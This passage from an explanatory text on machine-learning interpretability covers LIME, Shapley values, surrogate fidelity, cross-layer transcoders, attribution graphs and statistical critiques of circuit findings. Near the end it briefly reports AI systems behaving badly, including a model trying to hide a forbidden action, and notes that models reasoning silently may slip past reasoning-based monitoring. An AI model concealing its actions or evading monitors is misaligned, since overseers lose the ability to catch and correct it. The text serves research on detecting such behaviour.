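Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations like this help people recognise a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

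| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, and this kind of fault is easy to miss when a classifier gets most cases right. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also included no good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

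Another of their experiments did include a better classifier. They trained two versions of a model to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One version relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. It scored 94.0% on ordinary test messages but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. The other version, trained after the researchers removed many such clues, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the websites. Most of the lay people who compared LIME explanations of the two picked the version that did better on the websites, although the other had higher accuracy on the ordinary test.

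### What the coefficients describe

Taken by itself, a LIME explanation does well on all three criteria. Ribeiro and colleagues used only six or ten units per explanation, which is compact. Each weight can be read like a weight in logistic regression, though it is in units of probability and applies only near one input. The explanation's output is a simple sum. But the network doesn't compute its output by adding up scores for words or patches, so the explanation has no mechanistic faithfulness.

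A local surrogate might still identify the inputs that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by applying LIME to logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten inputs for any case. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the inputs these models used. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that, given enough samples, LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that inputs the model ignores get a weight of zero. They also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts when it explains a decision tree. A deep network has no short list of true reasons to compare the explanation with, so good results on transparent models don't guarantee good results on networks.

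The choice of units also limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of patches can explain this, because the colour is spread over the whole image. Another difficulty is that a removed unit has to be replaced with something. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that if LIME replaces patches with grey, patches that were already grey will seem to have no effect. A loan applicant's salary can only be replaced with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use.

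The choice of patches made a large difference in a study of scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) divided the page in several ways and explained the same network's predictions with each. They measured how similarly repeated runs ranked the patches (1 means identical rankings) and how much of the variation in the network's output the linear model accounted for (R², where 1 means all of it).

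| Way of dividing the page | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 squares | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Even with text boxes, the linear model missed more than 40% of the variation. SLIC gave more consistent rankings than Quickshift but fitted the network less well, so consistent explanations aren't necessarily accurate.

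Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the type of document, and earlier research had found that networks use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them the explanation based on text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. When they explained the same network with SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. This is probably because SLIC merged the small code with the background around it. An auditor who used these standard superpixels could therefore have missed the shortcut.

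Deleting words can leave nonsense that the network never saw in training. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model writes fluent alternatives instead. The method scored 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME on a measure of how well explanations pick out the important words.

### How wide the neighbourhood is

In the three-word example, giving all eight copies equal weight changes the explanation completely:

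| Word | Narrow neighbourhood | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| not | +0.300 | +0.075 |
| bad | +0.240 | −0.075 |
| funny | +0.160 | +0.175 |

In the wider neighbourhood, "funny" goes from least to most important, and "bad" now counts against the review. Neither column is wrong, because "bad" still follows "not" in most of the copies in the narrow neighbourhood but in only half of those in the wide one. A reader who sees only the weights can't tell which neighbourhood they describe.

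Garreau and von Luxburg show that a coefficient can reach zero or change sign as the width changes. *s-LIME* (2022) reports a case from a wine dataset in which all the coefficients were zero at a width of 0.1, and the order of importance differed between widths of 0.75 and 100. The width matters much less for a model that is itself linear, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that increasing it hardly changes the explanation.

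A narrow neighbourhood should give a more accurate explanation, since a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), the linear model does fit better as the width shrinks, but the explanations become less stable. If the width is too small, almost all the copies get weights close to zero. *GLIME* (2023) attributes LIME's instability on images, where the default width is 0.25, to this problem. At that width, a copy of the three-word review with one word missing would have a weight of about one ten-millionth, leaving the linear model almost nothing to learn from except the original review. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width.

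LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can also give different answers. *S-LIME* (2021) ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the five most important inputs each time, and only three inputs appeared consistently. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that drawing more copies makes the runs agree, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Some newer methods avoid the problem by using real cases instead of random ones. In *ITL-LIME* (2025), two such methods selected the same inputs on every run, while standard LIME's overlap between runs was 79% in one test and 87% in another.

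Perfect agreement between runs shows only that the randomness is gone. A method that always named the first five inputs in the table would also give the same answer on every run. Using more copies doesn't show which width to use either, because each width has its own stable answer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. Someone who receives a list of LIME weights usually doesn't know where the local model fails, so the comparison supports giving these explanations to experts more than to a rejected borrower. Rudin's objection that surrogates for whole networks are sometimes wrong about the original therefore applies to local surrogates too.

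### Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to divide up a prediction. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's winnings among its players. For the review, the players are the words. The method starts with no words and adds them one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the network's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

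Three words have six possible orders. "Bad" comes first in two of them and lowers the output by 0.4 both times. It comes last in two and raises the output by 0.5 both times. In the order "not", "bad", "funny" it raises the output by 0.2, and in the order "funny", "bad", "not" it lowers it by 0.6. Its average effect is −0.2 ÷ 6, or about −0.03. The averages for "not" and "funny" are about +0.12 and +0.22. Before rounding, the three add up to exactly 0.3, the difference between the network's output for the full review (0.8) and for an empty one (0.5).

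Lundberg and Lee, who introduced a popular family of such methods called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Both explain a prediction as a sum of one score per unit. Shapley values are the only such scores with three properties:

- The scores add up to the prediction being explained, starting from a baseline.
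- A missing unit gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much in every combination, the unit's score doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights don't produce these scores, but a different choice of weights in the same kind of regression does.

These properties remove the need to choose a width, but they don't make the explanation more faithful to the network's internal steps. The negative score for "bad" averages over reviews that nobody wrote, such as "bad" alone, and doesn't show that deleting "bad" from the actual review would make the output much worse. The user still has to choose a baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that none of the usual ways of weighting the copies can be assumed in advance to be better than the others. They also warn that someone who wants to stop people from contesting a decision can give them a misleading explanation.

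### What a score can't tell the reader

People often want to use these scores to predict what the model would do if an input changed. A positive score for income seems to mean that a higher income would help, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that three incomes are equally common and that two invented models use income alone to score loan applicants:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
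|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 70,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both models give an average score of 0.5, so for an applicant who earns 50,000, the Shapley value of income is 0.6 − 0.5, or +0.1, in both. Yet if the applicant's income rose to 70,000, the change would help under model A and ruin the application under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorem covers every method whose scores are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Scores are linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline. If the model could be any function in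 a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem shows that the scores alone can't guarantee a correct conclusion, though conclusions drawn from them may still be correct. A reader who already knows that a higher income never lowers the score can rule out model B. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete. In tests on eight datasets, LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output at the input) sometimes did better than the complete and linear methods.

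Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly to test it. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can raise the income in the application and look at the new score. This kind of check needs no surrogate, and it could have revealed how the pneumonia networks treated asthma.

### Explaining a closed language model with an open one

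Many language models are closed, so outsiders can send them text but can't see their weights. Researchers who want to study the inside of a model often use an open one and hope that the results also hold for closed models. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody has simplified it or fitted it to the closed model.

In June 2026, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this practice in *Surrogate Fidelity* on eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage of text. They took each model's log-odds for its answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. For every pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line based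 on the other's can account for.

| Quantity compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | all eleven | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | all eleven | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | all eleven | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | five open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after deleting a sentence | five open models | 0.843 |
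| How far that change points towards one answer | five open models | 0.201 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. The models agreed more on answers than on attributions in 360 of the 385 comparisons. The open models' internal attention fell on the same parts of the text, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms implies matching attributions.

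This conclusion is a little broad when applied to mechanisms. Two models with exactly the same internal steps would have to respond in the same way to a deleted sentence. The study compared coarser signs of similarity, such as attention patterns, and showed that these don't guarantee the same response.

The gap between predictions and attributions also depends on which questions one counts. Much of the 0.718 comes from models agreeing that the answer is yes or no. The medians for predictions and attributions were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose correct answer was no. When both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did, so models do not always agree more on answers than on reasons.

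An open model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of cases where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. In the remaining cases, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not help identify which predictions to trust.

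These comparisons need the closed model's probabilities, not just its text. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get probabilities from either.

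## Sparse replacement models of language models

Researchers can also build a surrogate inside a language model by replacing some of its layers with more readable ones. Each new layer has to match the output of the layer it replaces, so its steps are less able to differ from the network's than those of a tree or a LIME explanation, which only has to match the network's final output. Researchers use these surrogates to look for circuits, the small sets of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour.

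### Why single neurons resist explanation

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron is active for both French text and mentions of dogs, its weight in the next calculation has no single meaning. The network therefore isn't decomposable neuron by neuron, even though neurons are the obvious parts to study.

A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only one number, h, to store both whether a text mentions a dog (a) and whether it is in French (b). It can store h = a − b, then recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). An English text that mentions a dog gives h = 1, and a French text about cheese gives h = −1, so both values are recovered correctly in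 each case. The method fails only for French texts that mention a dog, where h is 0. If both properties are rare, such texts are very rare, so the network loses little by sharing the space.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without such overlap, if the model represents each property with its own combination of neurons. Either way, there may be units that are easier to read than the neurons, and an algorithm might be able to find them. An alternative is to train a language model with few connections from the start.

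### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, but it has many more units than the layer, and only a few are active at a time. These units are its learned features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They performed at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older method that describes a layer's activations as a sum of features without imitating the layer's computation.

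Similar features often appear in several successive layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder to deal with this. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain, each of its features takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

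Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a is the list of feature activations there. The encoder weights W_enc determine what each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets any weighted sum below a threshold to zero. The decoder weights W_dec determine what each feature adds to the output of each layer. The sum ŷ predicts the MLP layer's true output, y. An ordinary, per-layer transcoder has only the term with ℓ′ = ℓ.

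Training minimises the errors in these predictions plus a penalty for active features:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is roughly a count of the active features. The constant λ sets how much each active feature adds to the penalty, and c sets how quickly that amount levels off. The norm of W_dec measures the combined size of what a feature writes to all layers.

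Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model often gives the wrong output, partly because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

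### An exact match by construction

To explain an output, the researchers build a local replacement model for that one prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, so information moves between text positions as it did in the original run. They freeze the factors the network uses to rescale its activations as well.

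The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose a layer squares its input and the transcoder doubles it. For an input of 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so a correction of 3 makes them match. A transcoder with no features would match just as well with a correction of 9. But if the input changes to 4, the layer gives 16 and the corrected transcoder gives only 11. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test that, researchers have to change something in both models and compare the effects.

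### How a model completes "DAG"

With attention frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. Before its threshold, each feature's total is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

If feature s has an activation of 3 and its weight on feature t is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and the corrections, called error nodes.

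In one example, the 18-layer model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths lead to this output. Features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. Some of these letter features also activate features for "say DA_", and the paths join at features for "say DAG", which make that token more likely. Other features are active when the text is inside an acronym that already has its N. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

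The researchers drew this simple picture by hand from a more complicated graph. For example, they merged three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

They then tested the graph on the original model by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. Reversing the single feature for an A in second place barely affected the output until they made the change five times as strong.

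Part of this agreement is nearly automatic, because when attention is frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows almost entirely from fixed weights. Only the effects further along the path are a real test. The researchers also chose the range of layers in which each intervention had the largest effect on the output.

Broader tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in turn and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence in the graph. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over several layers, especially in the size of the effects, so a single arrow in a graph is more trustworthy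 than a long chain of them.

### Reading the graph

These surrogates are far from compact as a whole. Reading the labels of all 30 million features in Haiku's surrogate would take a person almost a year at one label per second. The graph for one output is much smaller, but it can still have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

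The trade-off is clear in a second acronym, for "The International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts that the graph includes and explains:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but that graph leaves out a lot of what produced the answer.

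Decomposability depends on the labels, which the mathematics doesn't supply, as with Wentworth's renamed sprinkler network. Somebody has to look at texts that activate a feature and guess what they have in common. Ameisen and colleagues could check their guesses for addition, because they could test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes. They had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as reasons for refusing a request.

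Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, so a feature labelled "say during" would cover only some of the cases in which the model says that word.

The procedure for computing an output from the graph is clear because it consists of sums and thresholds, but the graph may leave out important steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph linked its answer, "B", to the letter B beside the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Another graph covered a request for malicious software that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes,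 which have no inputs and no interpretation, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, later reproduced many of the findings on open models. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others compare attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They also point to evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. The transcoders break this structure into many separate features that work like entries in a table.

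### Comparing fidelity figures

Some more recent fidelity figures are much higher than 50%. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models store and retrieve facts about a user in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. Their per-layer replacement for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, matched the original model's most likely token 98.7% of the time. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report a replacement score of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes.

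| Researchers | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | same next token, on prompts with uncertain answers | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | same most likely token, on memory prompts | 98.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | replacement score | about 0.8 |

These results don't show that fidelity has doubled, because the tests differ and the replacement score isn't a rate of agreement. The memory prompts end in a fixed format that leaves few plausible continuations, and in one of the three tasks the model only has to choose between "add", "update", "delete" and "none". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately removed easy cases from their 50% test. They also let errors affect the attention layers, whereas the circuits that Mao and colleagues trace rely on frozen attention.

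A high match rate also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the circuit. Mao and colleagues found that, for two of the three memory tasks, switching off the ten most important features in the smallest model had no more effect than switching off random ones.

A replacement model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Lindsey and colleagues describe training a replacement for GPT-2 further to match the original's output probabilities. This reduced the gap between the two sets of probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the replacement explained GPT-2 slightly less well.

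### Two steps turned into one

In a real language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell whether a surrogate has found it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this problem with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two values differ. The first layer has four neurons:

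$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If c changes to 1, h becomes 0 and so does i. The network first checks each pair and then combines the results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected pairs with equal values. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a table of answers. The second step is essential in the original network,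 where cutting the link between the two layers destroys the result. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

The training penalty explains the difference. In a cross-layer transcoder, an active feature can write to a second layer with little increase in the penalty. If it writes with a strength of 1 to each of two layers, the combined norm is √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features would have norms of 1 each, for a total of 2. For nine layers, the totals are 3 and 9. Training therefore favours features that go straight from the input to a late result, provided the outputs still match.

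Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. If the chain only repeats the same information, shortening it simplifies the graph and loses little. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show at all.

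There is some evidence of the same problem in larger models. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, recites a well-known software licence. Where the next word is "sell", the per-layer version included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and did the same in a made-up licence. The cross-layer version had no such features, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The verb features make the per-layer explanation more plausible, but the true circuit is unknown, and the per-layer version could have added steps that don't exist.

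Commenters on this work raised several objections. One wanted to see an input on which the surrogate and the original gave different outputs, since an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A simplified table of answers, with one term for each "true" case, shows how this can happen:

$$i'=\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)+\text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

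It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. But for a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network has e = 2 and outputs 1, while every term in the table is 0. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs, since two circuits can agree on all of them and still work differently.

Another commenter asked whether the missing step mattered, since a single layer can compute this function. The reply was that the surrogate is supposed to show how this particular network solves the problem. The same commenter thought the transcoder might just have missed a feature in the licence example. That is a fair description of one example, but the penalty gives a reason to expect more like it. A third commenter had tried one of the suggested remedies, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, on a Qwen 3 model, and it made little difference to how the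 active features were distributed between layers.

Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its input values separately. When one input, whose first three values were 1, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, because using one memorised feature is sparser than using three general ones. The original layer treats that input like any other.

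The error shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the memorised point, the transcoder's first three outputs depend on all three inputs, whereas each output of the original layer depends only on its own input. Penalising differences between the two Jacobians removed the special feature but left some other features slightly distorted.

### Features that match single neurons

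Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons, which is unexpected if neurons are so hard to interpret. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For each feature, they looked for a neuron with nearly the same input and output weights, usually requiring a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. They call a feature with such a match a neuron feature.

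Neuron features are a minority in the transcoders but are active far more often than the others. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, they made up 5.9% of features and 57.9% of activations in the smallest model, and 37.1% of features and 82.8% of activations in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

The neuron features also account for most of what the transcoder captures of the layer's mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed Olah's suggestion and compared the Jacobian of one transcoder with that of the original layer, in a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The similarity was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features.

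The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many features appeared in both:

| Features in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features among these |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features found in both training runs. With 256,000 features, almost nine in ten neuron features reappeared, but only about 3% of the other features did. Someone who labels one of these other features and traces a circuit through it may therefore be describing a chance result of that training run. In one of the two types of transcoder tested, many of these features had also stayed close to their random starting weights.

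Shabalin and Piotrowski make neurons more useful as units of explanation by treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features and keeping only the strongest 50 or so in each layer. In an automated test, neurons at their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. With a small trained correction, a replacement model made of these neurons matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than one made of transcoders.

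Transcoders still have advantages. They reconstruct a layer's output more accurately, and at weaker activations their features are easier to interpret than neurons. They also represent very specific things much better. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red.

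It is less clear whether the model itself uses such combinations. A feature for "red" may be a useful description without being a step in the computation. The Jacobian-based test measures only the effects of small changes, so it could miss features that matter under larger ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to any neuron, which is consistent with the problem in the XOR network.

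### Several explanations that fit equally well

Two transcoders can have different features and be equally good at predicting a layer's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate that researchers fit to data, and asks whether the data allow only one answer. A fitted explanation depends on three choices: the questions it has to answer about the network, the kinds of explanation the researchers allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation, e, is the one with the lowest average error:

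$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set μ, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures how far that answer is from the true one. If several incompatible explanations share the lowest error, the task is non-identifiable.

Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the output stays the same. In an invented network, two neurons, u and v, both copy the input, and the output is the larger of the two. The circuit "u alone" passes this test, and so does "v alone". They are equally small, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between them. A researcher who found one and stopped would miss that either neuron is enough. Only further interventions, such as removing u while leaving v in place, reveal the whole arrangement.

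In another example, the XOR network, both kinds of transcoder reproduced the layers perfectly, so they had to be distinguished by cutting the link between the layers rather than by accuracy. The paper recommends asking more varied questions when a network has redundant paths, and restricting the allowed explanations when too many fit the data. If several remain, it suggests reporting all of them.

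The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

The equivalent for AI is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper does this with BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. After the researchers randomised all its weights, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss,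 because even random layers pass on some information about the words in a sentence. It shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the network has learned to use it.

Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders can also produce features that look meaningful in randomly initialised language models. Shi and colleagues cite a related experiment on trained models, in which autoencoders whose features barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A convincing label or a good score is therefore weak evidence unless the same method does clearly worse on a random network.

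*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making this comparison routinely. If a real network scores higher than all 20 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% limit. Randomising only one block of layers, or shuffling the labels in the data, makes the comparison more specific and takes little extra effort. Passing such a test still wouldn't make an explanation unique, since "u alone" and "v alone" could both do much better than chance.

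The paper argues that these problems call for a general statistical framework even as methods improve, because many of the improvements so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm also need evidence that rules out the alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses for later testing. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use attribution graphs this way, so the paper's criticism applies less to them than to people who treat a graph as a finished explanation.

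### Changing priorities at the laboratories

Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks in this way. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve specific safety problems directly.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Another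 is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have already behaved badly. An investigator who wants to know why a model tried to hide a forbidden action can start from a partial circuit and test it on that case, without a faithful copy of the whole network.

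## Language models trained with few connections

A transcoder imitates the layers of a language model that nobody designed to be readable. Researchers can instead train the language model itself to be easier to read and study it directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with most of the connections between neurons removed, leaving as few as 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero.

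### Removing connections during training

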